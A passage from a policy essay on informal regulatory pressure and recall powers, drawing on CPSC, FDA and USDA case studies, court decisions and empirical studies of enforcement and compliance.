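Judges look harder at informal pressure when it affects speech. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of titles it considered unsuitable for young people. It thanked them in advance for their cooperation and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. A police officer then visited to ask what they had done. One distributor stopped selling the listed books and returned unsold copies. The Supreme Court held that the system was unconstitutional. It rejected the state's argument that distributors were free to ignore the commission, which had no power to ban anything, because people "do not lightly disregard public officers' thinly veiled threats". It also allowed the publishers to sue, even though the commission had written only to their distributor.

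The Court applied the same principle in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). The National Rifle Association (NRA) claimed that Maria Vullo, then New York's chief financial regulator, had pressed insurers to drop it because of its views on guns. It said she had offered to overlook unrelated violations at Lloyd's, the insurance market, if Lloyd's stopped doing business with gun groups. All nine justices held that this conduct, if proven, would violate the First Amendment. Officials may criticize a group and urge others to shun it, but they may not use their powers to coerce others into punishing or suppressing its speech.

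These decisions show that judges can recognize coercion in a polite letter or a private meeting, even without an order. But both rest on the right to free speech, which a manufacturer of cribs or sprinklers can't usually invoke to keep a product on sale. A frontier developer asked to delay a model might argue that the model's code or output is speech. Neither decision settles that question, and the agency would presumably reply that it was concerned about a danger, not about anything the model expressed.

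### Buckyballs and the freedom to refuse

Defenders of informal pressure respond that the company can say no. Wu, who defends threats in fast-changing industries, makes this point and argues that an agency must take formal action if its threat fails, which limits its power. Brito replies that agencies would have no reason to make threats if companies could safely ignore them. Threats change what companies do, so a mistaken threat does damage even if the agency never carries it out.

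Brito's main example is Buckyballs, sets of small, powerful magnets that Maxfield & Oberton began selling as a desk toy in 2009. Children who swallowed the magnets could suffer blocked intestines and need surgery. The company added warnings and stopped supplying about 600 shops that didn't meet its new rules for keeping the sets away from children. The CPSC concluded that warnings were not working. In July 2012 it asked sellers of such magnets to stop selling them and recall those already sold. Eleven companies agreed, but Maxfield & Oberton and Zen Magnets did not.

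CPSC staff then contacted Maxfield & Oberton's main retailers and suggested that they stop selling the magnets, and Amazon, Urban Outfitters and others did. The company sent the agency its own plan on the afternoon it was due, and the CPSC opened a formal case the next morning. The case was meant to decide whether the magnets were too dangerous to sell, but the company closed in December 2012, before anyone had ruled. As Brito points out, the retailers had little reason to fight the CPSC over another company's product. Even if Maxfield & Oberton refused the agency's request, it couldn't make its retailers do the same.

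Much of this account comes from Craig Zucker, one of the company's founders, who had an obvious interest in how people saw it. Later events also make the lesson less clear. Zen Magnets kept fighting, and in 2016 a federal appeals court threw out a CPSC rule meant to keep such magnets off the market. Reports of children swallowing magnets then rose, and the CPSC issued a new rule in 2022. So a small company did refuse and win in court, but its victory may have put more children in danger.

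### How cooperation can turn into capture

The opposite fear is that the regulator and the company get along too well. Ayres and Braithwaite, who recommend cooperation, argue in their 1991 article *Tripartism* that the conditions that allow the two to cooperate also allow capture and corruption to develop.

One such condition is that the same people deal with each other repeatedly. An inspector who will be back next year can reward a manager for honesty, but the company also has time to reward the inspector for leniency, perhaps with a job offer. An inspector with discretion to overlook a minor breach can use it to get a company to fix a serious one, but can also overlook the serious one. Privacy encourages managers to admit mistakes, but it also prevents outsiders from noticing that an inspector has let a dangerous plant stay open.

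The usual precautions against capture make cooperation harder. Rotating inspectors gives them less time to build trust, and strict rules leave them with less to offer a company that cooperates. Ayres and Braithwaite would instead bring public interest groups into the bargaining. They also argue that some capture is desirable. For instance, an official who ignores a technical violation in exchange for a safety improvement worth far more has failed to enforce the law but has left the public better off.

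Their argument explains how cooperation could lead to capture but doesn't show how often it does. Parrillo counted about 2,400 CPSC recalls of children's products between 1989 and January 2024, only one of which led to a court challenge by the company. The lack of challenges could mean companies were afraid to fight or the agency asked for little.

Some evidence suggests that the CPSC asked for little. By law, its rules for infant products start from voluntary standards that the industry helps to write, and many of the rules copy those standards. Forcing a recall is also so expensive for the agency that it has good reason to accept a weaker plan. But the CPSC negotiated recalls of millions of drop-side cribs, which by some estimates had once made up half the market, and banned them in 2010. A lawyer for children's product manufacturers told Parrillo that the industry saw nothing wrong with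 the design but decided not to fight, and no company sued. An agency that served only the industry would have been unlikely to ban one of the industry's most popular products. Parrillo concludes that leniency alone never explains why an industry doesn't sue its safety regulator.

### Speed, cost and early warnings

Defenders of private bargaining can argue that it gets dangerous products off the market quickly. Fisher-Price's recall of the Rock 'n Play, an inclined sleeper for babies, partly supports them. On April 1, 2019, after new reports of deaths and preliminary findings that the sleeper was unsafe, the CPSC told the company that it planned to warn the public. The company asked for a fast-track recall three days later and announced the recall of 4.7 million sleepers on April 12, whereas a contested case could have taken years.

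But the CPSC had been investigating the sleeper confidentially since early 2018, while parents kept using it. It's also unclear how much the private talks contributed to the speed of the final steps. CPSC staff had accidentally sent unpublished data on the sleeper to *Consumer Reports*, which asked Fisher-Price for comment on the same day that the agency told the company of its plan. The agency and the company may both have hurried because they knew the story was about to come out.

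Bargaining also saves resources, which matters to an agency like the CPSC, with just over 500 staff covering thousands of products. But the saving benefits the public only if the terms are adequate, and an overstretched agency is especially likely to accept poor ones.

Confidentiality may encourage companies to report problems early, much as the mine safety directors in Braithwaite's fieldwork took inspectors aside. A manager who expects a press release the next morning will probably call a lawyer first. But companies also report because they have a legal duty to tell the CPSC about product defects, and recent settlements with companies accused of failing to do so have averaged several million dollars each. It's hard to say how many reports the agency would lose if it made more of its negotiations public.

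### What refusal costs

In *General Electric v. Jackson* (2010), General Electric (GE) challenged the idea that a company can simply refuse a clean-up order. Under the federal law on hazardous waste sites, the EPA can order a company to clean up a site that may pose an imminent and substantial danger. The company can't immediately ask a court to review the order. It can do the work and then try to get its money back, or it can refuse and wait for the EPA to sue. If it refuses without sufficient cause, it risks daily fines and damages of up to three times the government's clean-up costs.

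GE argued that this was unconstitutional, partly because an order does harm as soon as the EPA issues it. GE said that investors sell the company's shares, its brand suffers and lenders charge it more before a judge hears the case. The appeals court in Washington ruled against GE. It held that a company could get a hearing by refusing to comply, and would owe penalties only if a judge found that it had no good reason to refuse. It also held that losses caused by the market's reaction did not entitle the company to an earlier hearing. GE also pointed out that very few companies refused these orders. The court replied that many might comply because they believed they were responsible for the waste.

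That settled the constitutional question, but GE could still be right that the losses make refusal impractical. The losses are probably small for a conglomerate with an order at one site and much larger for a company whose name is on a single type of product. Leachco, a family business, refused to recall its infant loungers after the CPSC linked them to two deaths. The agency issued a public warning in January 2022, and Amazon and other large retailers stopped selling the loungers. In 2024 an administrative judge ruled that CPSC staff had not proved their case, but by then Leachco had long since lost those retailers' business. Boppy, a larger company, had agreed in 2021 to recall 3.3 million loungers. The manufacturers' lawyer told Parrillo that a handful of retailers account for 80 to 85 percent of the market in almost any industry, so an agency that wins them over can put a company out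 of business.

Such losses can be fair, since a warning about a dangerous product is meant to stop people from buying it. The objection is strongest when the agency is wrong, because the company loses sales before anyone has tested the evidence.

A company that sues to prevent a warning may end up publicizing the accusation. ERGO Baby, which makes baby carriers, sued in 2011 to stop the CPSC from posting a report that linked one of its products to an infant's death. The judge found the report materially inaccurate, ruled for the company, and agreed to keep its name secret. Consumer groups appealed the secrecy, and in 2014 a higher court made the company's identity public.

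Unlike the clean-up orders in GE's case, a recall request can stay private. The market can't react to a private request, so a company may lose little by refusing until the agency goes public. Amazon, which sells almost everything, has less to fear from publicity. In March 2025 it sued the CPSC, which wanted to make it responsible for recalling products that other companies sell through its warehouses. Parrillo suggests that Amazon could risk the fight because it depends less on the CPSC's goodwill and on a reputation for safety than a company that sells only baby products.

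## Whether recall powers change what companies do: food, drugs and consumer products

If the threat view is right, reluctant companies should act sooner once an agency gains a recall power, and refuse more often where the agency has none. US law allows a rough test because Congress has granted recall powers unevenly. The FDA gained one for food in 2011, but it couldn't order a recall of ordinary drugs when a maker of teething tablets refused its recall request in 2017. The Agriculture Department has none for meat. The CPSC revived its imminent-hazard power in July 2026, after nearly 40 years.

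None of these comparisons is a clean experiment. The FDA's staff handbook, the *Regulatory Procedures Manual*, defines a recall as the removal or correction of a product that breaks the law and "against which the agency would initiate legal action", such as seizure. A company that refuses a recall request can therefore expect some kind of legal trouble even where the FDA can't order a recall. So the comparisons test only how much a recall power adds to the threats an agency already has, not whether threats work at all.

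### Preparing a food recall order

Most steps in the 2011 food recall law are quick, but the first, the finding of serious danger, can take months. It rests on a health hazard evaluation, a review by a committee of FDA scientists. For years after the law passed, staff could not start the formal process under the agency's interim procedures until the committee had finished.

FDA guidance lists the evidence that can go into the finding, including inspection reports, tests on the food or the factory, outbreak data and complaints. Staff also consider whether people cook the food before eating it and whether vulnerable groups, such as infants and elderly people, eat it. Salmonella in ready-to-eat food and botulinum toxin in any food generally count as serious enough. The list also includes a company's failure to start a recall itself, so a refusal can slightly strengthen the case for an order.

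### The kratom order

The FDA can move fast once it begins the formal process, as it did with Triangle Pharmanaturals in 2018. Oregon health officials had collected two samples of the company's kratom from a shop in Tigard, and the FDA collected four more. All six tested positive for salmonella. The agency was investigating a salmonella outbreak in several states at the time, and according to FDA (2018), the company denied the agency's investigators access to records and employees refused to discuss the findings.

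On March 30, the FDA sent the company a formal letter offering it the chance to recall the products and warning that an order to stop distribution could follow within 24 hours. The company didn't comply, and the FDA ordered it to stop distribution on March 31. The company then let the deadline for requesting a hearing pass. The FDA issued the recall order on April 2, three days after the letter, and announced it on April 3. CIFOR's *IMPORTANT FDA INFORMATION* (2018) reproduces a notice to state officials that gives the April 2 date. The FDA didn't wait for proof that the products had made anyone ill, and the strains it found in them did not match those in the outbreak.

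Triangle was an unusual company, though. It had opened in Las Vegas only in April 2017, according to The Rose Sheet's *Las Vegas Kratom Marketer Rolls Dice On FDA's Mandatory Recall Authority* (2018), so it had little reputation to protect. It also had little reason to want the FDA's goodwill, because the agency was telling people to avoid kratom from any manufacturer. A drug company with applications pending at the FDA has much more reason to want that goodwill.

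Both views can explain what happened. Even a credible threat fails against a few companies, and a year-old seller of a product that the FDA wants off the market is likely to be one of them. But Triangle also had less to fear from lawsuits and lost sales than an established brand would, so its refusal fits the idle-power view too. The case does show that the FDA's commissioner will sign an order when a company ignores a formal letter, which a food company could reasonably have doubted before April 2018.

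### Slow recalls under the new power

Most reluctant companies never receive a formal letter. The inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the FDA's parent department, examined how such cases went after the FDA gained its new power. *The Food and Drug Administration's Food-Recall Process Did Not Always Ensure* (2017) covers 30 of the 1,557 recalls reported to the FDA between October 2012 and May 2015. Auditors chose cases with warning signs, such as long delays, heavy FDA involvement or media coverage. Twenty-three of the 30 were in the most dangerous of the FDA's three classes.

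The companies took a median of 29 days, and an average of 57, to start these recalls after the FDA learned of a possible hazard. Two companies started before the FDA knew of a problem. A smoked salmon firm recalled its fish four days after the FDA told it about listeria, a bacterium that is especially dangerous to pregnant women and infants. The supplement maker Nutrex Research waited 303 days after a warning letter. It disputed that its product was unlawful and gave away free samples for more than eight months of that time.

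The cheese maker Oasis Brands took 81 days to recall all its affected products, which also contained listeria. During that time the owner agreed to suspend production and stop distribution, but then had trays of cheese packaged and shipped despite knowing about a positive test. At least nine people fell ill and an infant died. A court sentenced the owner to 15 months in prison. Neither the voluntary agreement nor the FDA's unused recall power kept the cheese off the market.

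The auditors' findings on health hazard evaluations help explain why the power did so little. In 14 of the 30 recalls, FDA scientists had no similar earlier case to rely on, so they had to write a new evaluation. In 12 of those 14, the company started its recall before the evaluation was complete. The scientists typically finished these 12 evaluations 111 days after the FDA learned of the hazard. So when these companies started their recalls, the FDA's own procedures did not yet allow it to send even the formal letter that comes before an order.

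This supports the idle-power view, because the companies recalled their products when there was almost no chance of a prompt order. But they may not have known how far the FDA had got with its evaluation, and a company that expects an order next month can still be responding to the threat. The FDA might also have sped up the evaluation if a company had openly defied it.

Officials disagreed about how much evidence they needed. The law requires a "reasonable probability" of serious harm, but some staff told the auditors they needed "water tight" proof, while others thought less was enough. The FDA also told the auditors that it needs stronger evidence when a company is reluctant to recall. Companies were sometimes slow to hand over information the scientists needed. The threat of an order was therefore probably weakest against reluctant companies, where it was most needed.

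The audit can't show whether recalls became faster after 2011, because it includes none from before that year. The 30 recalls might have been even slower without the new recall power. Comparing them with earlier recalls wouldn't isolate the effect of that power, because the same law also let the FDA suspend a food facility's registration. If companies became more cooperative after 2011, they might have feared suspension more than a recall order.

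### Are most food recalls fast?

The FDA objected that the 30 recalls were "extreme outliers". Like Gottlieb, it cited an average delay of less than four days, and it put the average for the most dangerous products at less than three. With delays that short, a recall order would have little time to make a difference.

The HHS Office of Inspector General did not check the FDA's averages but doubted them. The FDA's recall database had no field for the date when the agency first learned of a hazard. The database also had the wrong starting date for 11 of the 30 recalls, by an average of 16 days. The average delay for the 30 recalls was 33 days according to the dates in the FDA's system, but 57 days according to the auditors' review of the files.

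The FDA could be right about recalls in general even if the auditors are right about these 30. If the 30 recalls took 57 days each and the other 1,527 took no time, the average for all 1,557 would be about one day. Most companies seem to recall quickly, and a small group holds out for weeks or months. A recall power is meant for that small group, so the FDA's average is weak evidence of whether the power works.

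The average also covers only the time before a recall begins, and products can stay on the shelves long after that. In a voluntary recall, the FDA can only ask the company for progress reports, but it can require them under a recall order. In 7 of the 30 recalls, the FDA asked for reports and the company never sent any. In another, FDA staff found a supplement with an undeclared allergen still on sale in three shops about 300 days after the company announced its recall.

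Retailers can keep selling a recalled product even when the manufacturer cooperates. A threat that persuades the manufacturer has no effect on a shop manager who hasn't heard about the recall. In 2025, an outbreak of infant botulism led to a recall of baby formula, which has its own recall rules. Officials made more than 4,000 checks on shops and found the formula still for sale at over 175 locations in 36 states, according to FDA (2025). In one case, a discount on the formula began five days after the manufacturer had recalled everything it made.

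### What happened when the FDA considered an order

USPlabs, a diet supplement company, was one of two companies in the audit that acted quickly once an order became a real possibility. It started its recall three days after the FDA's formal letter, though the FDA had known about the problem for around two months.

The other was nSpired Natural Foods, which made nut butters. The FDA found salmonella in its plant on March 7, 2014. Later that month the agency learned that the uncommon strain matched samples from two people who had fallen ill, and genetic sequencing confirmed a match in May. The company did not agree to a recall until August 15, which was 161 days after the FDA found the bacteria. According to the auditors' timeline, the FDA considered using its recall power that day. The recall began four days later. At least 14 people in 11 states had fallen ill.

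Both cases suggest that the power had little effect until the FDA was ready to use it, and then a large one. If so, the FDA got less out of its power than it could have, because it so rarely moved to use it.

But the auditors' timeline doesn't show whether anyone told nSpired that the FDA was considering an order. The FDA also tends to consider one only after months of gathering evidence, and the evidence itself may have persuaded the company. Two cases out of 30 aren't enough to rule that out.

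The FDA has since tried to reach that point sooner. In April 2016 it set up a team of senior officials to push the hardest food cases forward. That June, the auditors sent the agency an early warning and recommended deadlines for raising the idea of a recall with a company and for starting the formal process if the company refused. The FDA's 2021 manual includes a timeline for recalls of the most dangerous foods, with options for staff if a company doesn't act. An audit of recalls since then would be a good test of the threat view, because the law has stayed the same while an order has become more practical.

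### Meat recalls without a recall power

The Agriculture Department's inspection service can also put pressure on a meat plant by detaining suspect products or withdrawing its inspectors. Withdrawing them is more drastic, because the plant can't operate without inspectors.

In Feedstuffs' *Mandatory vs. voluntary recalls and FSMA* (2019), a former department official argues that this arrangement works better than the FDA's recall power. The official's main example is the largest meat recall in US history, which Westland-Hallmark agreed to within hours of the department's request. Bart Stupak, who chaired a congressional hearing in 2008, seemed astonished and asked what the department had on the company. The official replied that it had solid evidence that animals had entered the plant without proper inspection for more than two years. If the company had refused, the department could have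 detained its meat and withdrawn the inspectors.

The department turned down a chance to seek a recall power. In 2007 David Acheson, the FDA's new head of food protection, asked the official to join him in requesting one for both agencies. The official objected that the offer to the company and the hearing could delay a recall by three days, whereas meat companies might "talk lawyer talk for a few hours" before giving in. The official regards the kratom case as proof, since the FDA took four days to go from its letter to its announcement.

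That criticism is only partly fair. Contaminated kratom could stay in shops until the recall order, but after one day the FDA had already ordered Triangle to stop distributing it. A recall order under the 2011 law also binds the company. The official suggests the power isn't mandatory because the FDA's guidance on it is labeled "nonbinding", but that label applies only to the guidance document.

The official's larger point holds up better. If a recall power were essential, companies should refuse the Agriculture Department more often than they refuse the FDA, and by this account they refuse less. That doesn't support the idle-power view, however, because meat companies face a stronger threat than a recall order. The department can withdraw the inspectors already in a plant without first completing months of scientific review, and the plant then starts losing money at once. In the bargaining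 model, both the chance of the penalty and the loss it would cause are high.

The only evidence for all this is the account of a former official who helped run the system, and it gives no figures for how quickly meat companies respond. Inspectors who visit every day may also catch problems before a company has much to lose from a recall. Plants may also agree to recalls to stay on good terms with those inspectors, not because they fear a shutdown.

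One detail in the column fits the idle-power view. The official asked Acheson whether any company had refused an FDA recall request, and Acheson mentioned only one, a pet food company with a salmonella problem. If refusals were that rare before 2011, the new power could hardly have reduced them. It could still have shortened delays, which were the main problem in the inspector general's audit.

### The teething tablets

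Drugs are a closer comparison with food, because the FDA requests recalls of both but can't order a drug recall. Standard Homeopathic Company sold Hyland's teething tablets for babies, which contained belladonna, a toxic plant. Homeopathic products are supposed to contain only tiny amounts of such substances. The FDA began inspecting the company's Los Angeles factory in September 2016. In October, the company stopped making and shipping the tablets, but shops still had stock.

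In January 2017, the FDA announced that laboratory tests had found uneven amounts of belladonna in certain teething tablets, sometimes far more than the label stated. The agency had contacted the company about a recall, but wrote in its alert, *Certain Homeopathic Teething Products*, that the company "has not agreed to conduct a recall". More than two weeks later, a reporter easily found the tablets for sale on the shopping site Groupon, according to The Daily Beast's *Why Is This Company Selling a Toxin for Children*. Congresswoman Rosa DeLauro was then seeking support for a bill to let the FDA order drug recalls.

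The FDA sent Standard Homeopathic Company a formal recall request on April 10, Food Poisoning Bulletin reported, and the company had agreed by April 13. Its chief executive, J.P. Borneman, said in the recall notice that it was "appropriate to do what our regulating agency has formally requested", but Consumerist's *Hyland’s Officially Recalls All Homeopathic Baby Teething Tablets* (2017) attributed the decision to the threat of other FDA action.

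The table compares this case with the food cases. The clocks don't start at quite the same point, so only large differences mean much.

| Product | Could the FDA order a recall? | Time from first sign of the hazard to the recall | Time from formal letter to the recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| USPlabs supplements | Yes | About 2 months | 3 days |
| nSpired nut butters | Yes | 165 days | No formal letter |
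| Oasis cheese | Yes | 81 days | No formal letter |
| Hyland's teething tablets | No | Nearly 7 months after the inspection began | 3 days at most |

These cases show little sign that companies acted more slowly when the FDA had no recall power. The tablets, which the FDA could not order recalled, took only slightly longer than most of the others, and Nutrex held out even longer when the FDA did have the power. The last column shows a clearer pattern. USPlabs and Standard Homeopathic both gave in within about three days of a formal letter, although the FDA could have followed up with an order only against USPlabs.

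A formal letter may work because it shows the company that the agency has made up its mind and will take the next step, whether that is an order, a lawsuit or more bad publicity. That would be a kind of threat, but one that doesn't depend on a recall power. Two companies are too few to establish this. Standard Homeopathic had also stopped making the tablets months earlier, so it had less to lose from a recall than a company whose product was still selling well.

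Differences between companies mattered too. According to the University of Utah's *Homeopathic teething tablets and gels* (2017), Raritan Pharmaceuticals recalled three belladonna products in November 2016. Standard Homeopathic recalled its products about five months later. The FDA couldn't order either company to act, so its legal powers don't explain the gap. The pharmacy chain CVS marketed two of Raritan's three products, and a large chain may have been less willing than a specialist manufacturer to argue about a poison in a baby product.

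### The water heater lawsuit

On July 22, 2026, the Justice Department filed the suit that revived the CPSC's imminent-hazard power. It concerned Lakkzoom immersion heaters, metal rods that plug into the wall and heat the water in a bucket, bath or pool. They cost about $20 to $40, and the companies had sold at least 98,000 of them in the US. The Department of Justice's *Complaint for Permanent Declaratory and Ancillary Relief* (2026) says the CPSC has identified at least 235 fire-related incidents since December 2022. When CPSC staff switched on three of the heaters out of water, flames escaped from all three within 70 seconds. Other heaters at a similar price shut themselves off.

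The government asked the court to declare the heaters imminently hazardous, stop their sale and import, and order a recall with full refunds. Arnold & Porter pointed out that the government did not say whether the CPSC had first asked the companies for a voluntary recall.

Ordinary bargaining would have been difficult in any case. The manufacturer is based in Ningbo and the seller in Changsha, both in China. They sold the heaters through a large US shopping platform, which stored and shipped the goods for them, so they needed no shop or warehouse of their own in the country. Arnold & Porter wrote that it was unclear whether the companies had any presence in the US, and so whether winning against them would achieve much. In the bargaining model, an order that nobody can enforce against a company does it no harm. Bad publicity may also do it little harm if few customers know the brand and it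 can sell the same heater under another name.

The CPSC had dealt with similar heaters before. In January 2025, it told owners of HAIYEATBNB heaters to throw them away, and said no refund or repair was available because the manufacturer refused to cooperate (CPSC, 2025). It issued a similar warning about Laboomkey heaters that June, again after a refusal. But FXswede AB, which sold ToolGuards heaters on Amazon, offered customers a full refund after 19 reports of overheating, melting or fire, Daily Voice reported.

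The imminent-hazard power existed in all three cases, so it can't explain why one company recalled its heaters and two refused. The refusals fit the prediction that companies ignore an unused power, but a company that no US court can reach might also ignore one that is used often. These cases are therefore poor evidence of how a US manufacturer would react to the same threat.

The CPSC could still use an imminent-hazard suit to stop sales when the company responsible isn't afraid of a court order, won't recall the product and can't be made to. If the court grants the order, the Consumer Product Safety Act bars everyone, including the platform, from selling the product. A voluntary recall has the same legal effect, but a public warning doesn't.

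The government did not sue until three and a half years after customers began to report fires in late 2022. Congress allowed courts to grant temporary relief in such cases, which one might expect in an emergency, but the government's complaint listed only permanent relief.

### Signs of change since the lawsuit

The CPSC meant the suit to be the first of several. In announcing it, the agency said it had set up a Section 12 task force to find suitable cases and make the power a regular part of enforcement. It linked the effort to the Trump administration's campaign against dangerous foreign imports. Arnold & Porter noted that the agency's plan for 2026 also gives priority to imminent-hazard suits against companies that are unwilling to recall products. Those could include American companies.

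If the power had been idle, companies that now expect more suits should start to agree to recalls faster. Lawyers who advise manufacturers have noticed the change. Ellis (2026), in *CPSC Revives Rarely Used “Imminent Hazard” Authority in Water Heater Enforcement Action*, described the suit as a departure from the agency's usual practice of negotiating recalls and advised companies to engage with the CPSC early. But advice to clients doesn't show that any company has changed its behavior.

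The CPSC's conduct changed less than the announcement might suggest. On August 6, two weeks after the suit, CPSC (2026) warned that Balbali electric kettles can spray hot steam or liquid, and told people to stop using them and throw them away. It had used the same tool, a public warning, against the earlier heaters. One case is weak evidence about a policy, but companies watching for a second suit would have seen another warning instead.

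Even if recalls do become faster, it will be hard to credit the lawsuit. Several other things changed at the CPSC in the same few months:

- In August 2026, it announced a settlement of nearly $17 million with Johnson Health Tech Trading, which had been slow to report treadmills that sped up or stopped unexpectedly.
- The Senate confirmed two new commissioners that month. This restored the quorum that the agency needs to make rules and approve penalties, according to MSLaw's *Recapping a Busy Few Weeks at the Consumer Product Safety Commission*.
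- In October, Peter Feldman, the acting chairman, used a speech to highlight criminal enforcement over dangerous products, as CPSC (2026) announced.

A treadmill maker that recalls a product early in 2027 might do so because it fears a large fine or a criminal case, without considering Section 12.

The choice of defendants limits what other companies can learn. An agency reviving a long-neglected power has good reason to avoid losing its first case, and two distant companies that may never appear in court are fairly safe defendants. But if the government wins because nobody defends the case, a large US manufacturer with good lawyers will still not know whether the power would survive a serious legal challenge. A suit against an American company that had refused a recall would be a much stronger signal and a better test of the threat view.

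Another court decision may matter more for products like the heaters. On November 24, 2026, a federal court in Maryland dismissed Amazon's lawsuit over its responsibility for other companies' products. According to the CPSC, the orders Amazon had challenged treat it as the distributor of more than 400,000 hazardous products. If the decision stands, the agency can bargain with a US company that handles the goods instead of depending on sellers in Ningbo or Changsha to answer its letters. Amazon can't avoid a penalty by changing its name, although it can resist for a long time, as it did by fighting these orders in court for well over a year.

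## What statistical studies of enforcement threats have found

A single recall rarely shows whether the company would have acted without the threat of an order. Pollution control offers better evidence, because large US factories must report their discharges every month. Researchers can therefore see violations even without an inspection or penalty, and can compare hundreds of factories before and after a regulator acts.

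### Why firms obey when penalties are few and small

In 1988 the economist Winston Harrington tried to explain a puzzle about the EPA. *Regulatory Dealing*, a later article on the same problem, breaks the puzzle into three facts: the agency rarely pursues the violations it observes, the firms it does pursue can expect penalties that are small compared with the cost of obeying the law, and yet firms obey much of the time.

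Harrington's explanation was that firms care about how closely the regulator will watch them in future. In his model, the regulator sorts firms into a lenient group, with few inspections and light penalties, and a strict group, with more inspections and heavier fines. A firm moves to the strict group if an inspector catches it breaking the rules, and can return only by obeying them.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that obeying the rules costs a firm $10,000 a year. In the lenient group, the firm has a 20 percent chance of being inspected each year. If the inspector finds a violation, the firm pays nothing but moves to the strict group, where an inspector comes every year and the fine for a violation is $8,000. A firm in the strict group that obeys the rules has a 10 percent chance each year of moving back to the lenient group.

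The firm does best to obey only while it is in the strict group, even though paying the fine looks cheaper than obeying. If it always breaks the rules, it will get stuck in the strict group and pay $8,000 every year. If it obeys only while it is in the strict group, it will spend an average of ten years there for every five in the lenient group, at an average cost of about $6,700 a year. It will then obey two-thirds of the time and never pay a fine.

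A small fine can keep a firm obeying even if the regulator never imposes it. The firm would stop obeying if the regulator abolished the fine, but someone who counted penalties might conclude that the fine had no effect. This pure shadow effect depends on the firm expecting to deal with the same regulator for years, which a meat plant does but an overseas seller of water heaters may not.

Later work weakened Harrington's explanation without ruling it out. Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, showed that the result depends heavily on assuming that all firms are identical and that the regulator knows their compliance costs. *Regulatory Dealing* offers a different explanation, in which the agency tolerates some violations to get firms to comply elsewhere. Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory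 Enforcement*, tested the model in a laboratory, where participants moved between two inspection groups. Participants' behavior changed less sharply than the model predicts, which Cason and Gangadharan attribute to people's limited ability to work out the best strategy.

### How one fine affects other mills

The firm in Harrington's model responds to its own record. Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance*, asked whether firms also respond to enforcement against their neighbors. They used EPA records on 217 large pulp and paper mills from 1988 to 1996. State agencies regulated the mills in most of the 23 jurisdictions, and regional EPA offices did so in the rest. They studied two pollutants that every mill discharges: suspended solids and organic waste that uses up oxygen in the water.

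The mills committed 423 violations, but regulators imposed only 24 fines, averaging $48,000. Shimshack and Ward estimated how the chance of a violation in a given month changed if the regulator had fined any mill in the jurisdiction during the previous year. They estimated separately whether the fined mill responded more than the others. They also allowed for differences between states, seasons and years, and for regulators' tendency to inspect the worst mills most often.

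| What the regulator did | Violations in the following year | Violations in the year after that |
|---|---|---|
| Fined any mill in the state | Fell by about 64 percent across the state | Fell by about 27 percent, which could be chance |
| Fined this particular mill | No clear extra effect | No clear extra effect |
| Issued a formal notice or order without a fine | No effect detected | No effect detected |
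| Inspected this mill | Fell, but much less than after a fine | No effect detected |

Other mills in the state therefore improved almost as much as the one that was fined. A 10 percent larger fine reduced violations by only about 1 percent. Mills exceeded their limits in only about 12 of every 1,000 monthly readings, so the 64 percent reduction means that a typical fine would prevent roughly 8 violations per 1,000 readings.

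Violations might have fallen even without the fines, because regulators may fine mills after an unusually bad spell. Shimshack and Ward partly address this by noting that bad spells lasted about three months, while fines came more than five months after the violation on average. But a state might also elect a tougher governor, whose reputation could lead mills to clean up at the same time as fines increased. The 24 fines all came from eight jurisdictions, so a few such changes could distort the estimate.

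The mills measured their own pollution, so managers worried by a neighboring mill's fine might have underreported their pollution. Shimshack and Ward checked for this by comparing months with and without an inspector present. They found no sign of false reporting, which can bring a prison sentence.

This spillover is the closest these studies have come to measuring a shadow effect. The other mills paid no fine and received no order, but they changed their behavior, apparently because they now thought a fine was more likely. A shadow effect is supposed to work the same way, but these mills were responding to a power the regulator had just used rather than one it had left unused.

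The large response suggests that many mills had doubted the regulator would penalize them until they saw a neighbor pay a penalty. The effect also seems to have faded within two years, though the second-year estimate is too uncertain to show by how much. Both findings fit the view that companies stop expecting a regulator to use a power when they don't see it used.

Shimshack and Ward found no effect from formal notices. This need not conflict with the recall cases, in which USPlabs and Standard Homeopathic were each asked in a formal letter to do one thing and gave in within days. Shimshack and Ward measured whether mills stayed within their limits over the next two years. They also had only 44 notices and orders to study, so they could easily have missed a modest effect.

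### Owning up under threat

Spillovers show that enforcement can make companies obey a rule. Studies of the EPA's Audit Policy test whether enforcement also makes them volunteer information. Under this policy, which began in 1995, the agency reduces or waives penalties for a company that finds its own violation, reports it promptly, fixes it and takes steps to prevent another. By 2020, more than 10,000 organizations had reported violations at nearly 28,000 facilities, according to EPA (2021).

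*Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel, 2008) found that facilities were more likely to disclose their own violations if the EPA had recently inspected or taken action against them, or had singled them out for closer attention. The EPA sometimes made the threat explicit. *Coming Clean...and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2007) quotes a letter inviting small steel mills to disclose violations "before EPA and authorized states begin increased inspections of minimills".

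An earlier version of the 2008 study, *Turning Themselves In*, also tested whether secrecy encourages companies to disclose problems. Some states let companies keep their internal environmental audits confidential. The study found no evidence that these laws led to more disclosure, but some evidence that laws protecting companies from penalties did. This bears on the argument that companies will stop reporting problems unless agencies negotiate in private, since companies in this program, at least, seem to have cared more about punishment than about secrecy.

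*Corporate Self-Policing and the Environment* found no evidence that inspections or enforcement increased disclosure, which conflicts with Short and Toffel's result on inspections. It compared all 551 companies that used the Audit Policy between October 1998 and September 2000 with 551 that had not used it but had been found breaking an environmental law. The comparison group may explain some of the conflict. Regulators had caught those companies, presumably often through inspections, so regularly inspected companies were more likely to be in the group. Short and Toffel's result is more plausible, but it isn't settled.

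Even if threats lead companies to disclose more violations, those violations may not be very dangerous. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, found that companies typically disclosed minor violations, often a failure to file a report. Similarly, EPA's own figures show that more than half of the disclosures concerned violations of reporting rules under a single law on hazardous chemicals.

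Toffel and Short (2011), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, found that companies that disclosed violations tended to comply better with the law afterwards and to improve their environmental performance. Regulators also moved inspectors away from these companies, which makes the compliance figures harder to interpret because fewer inspections mean fewer chances to find a violation. The improvement in environmental performance is better evidence that the companies really changed.

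### Promises that companies keep

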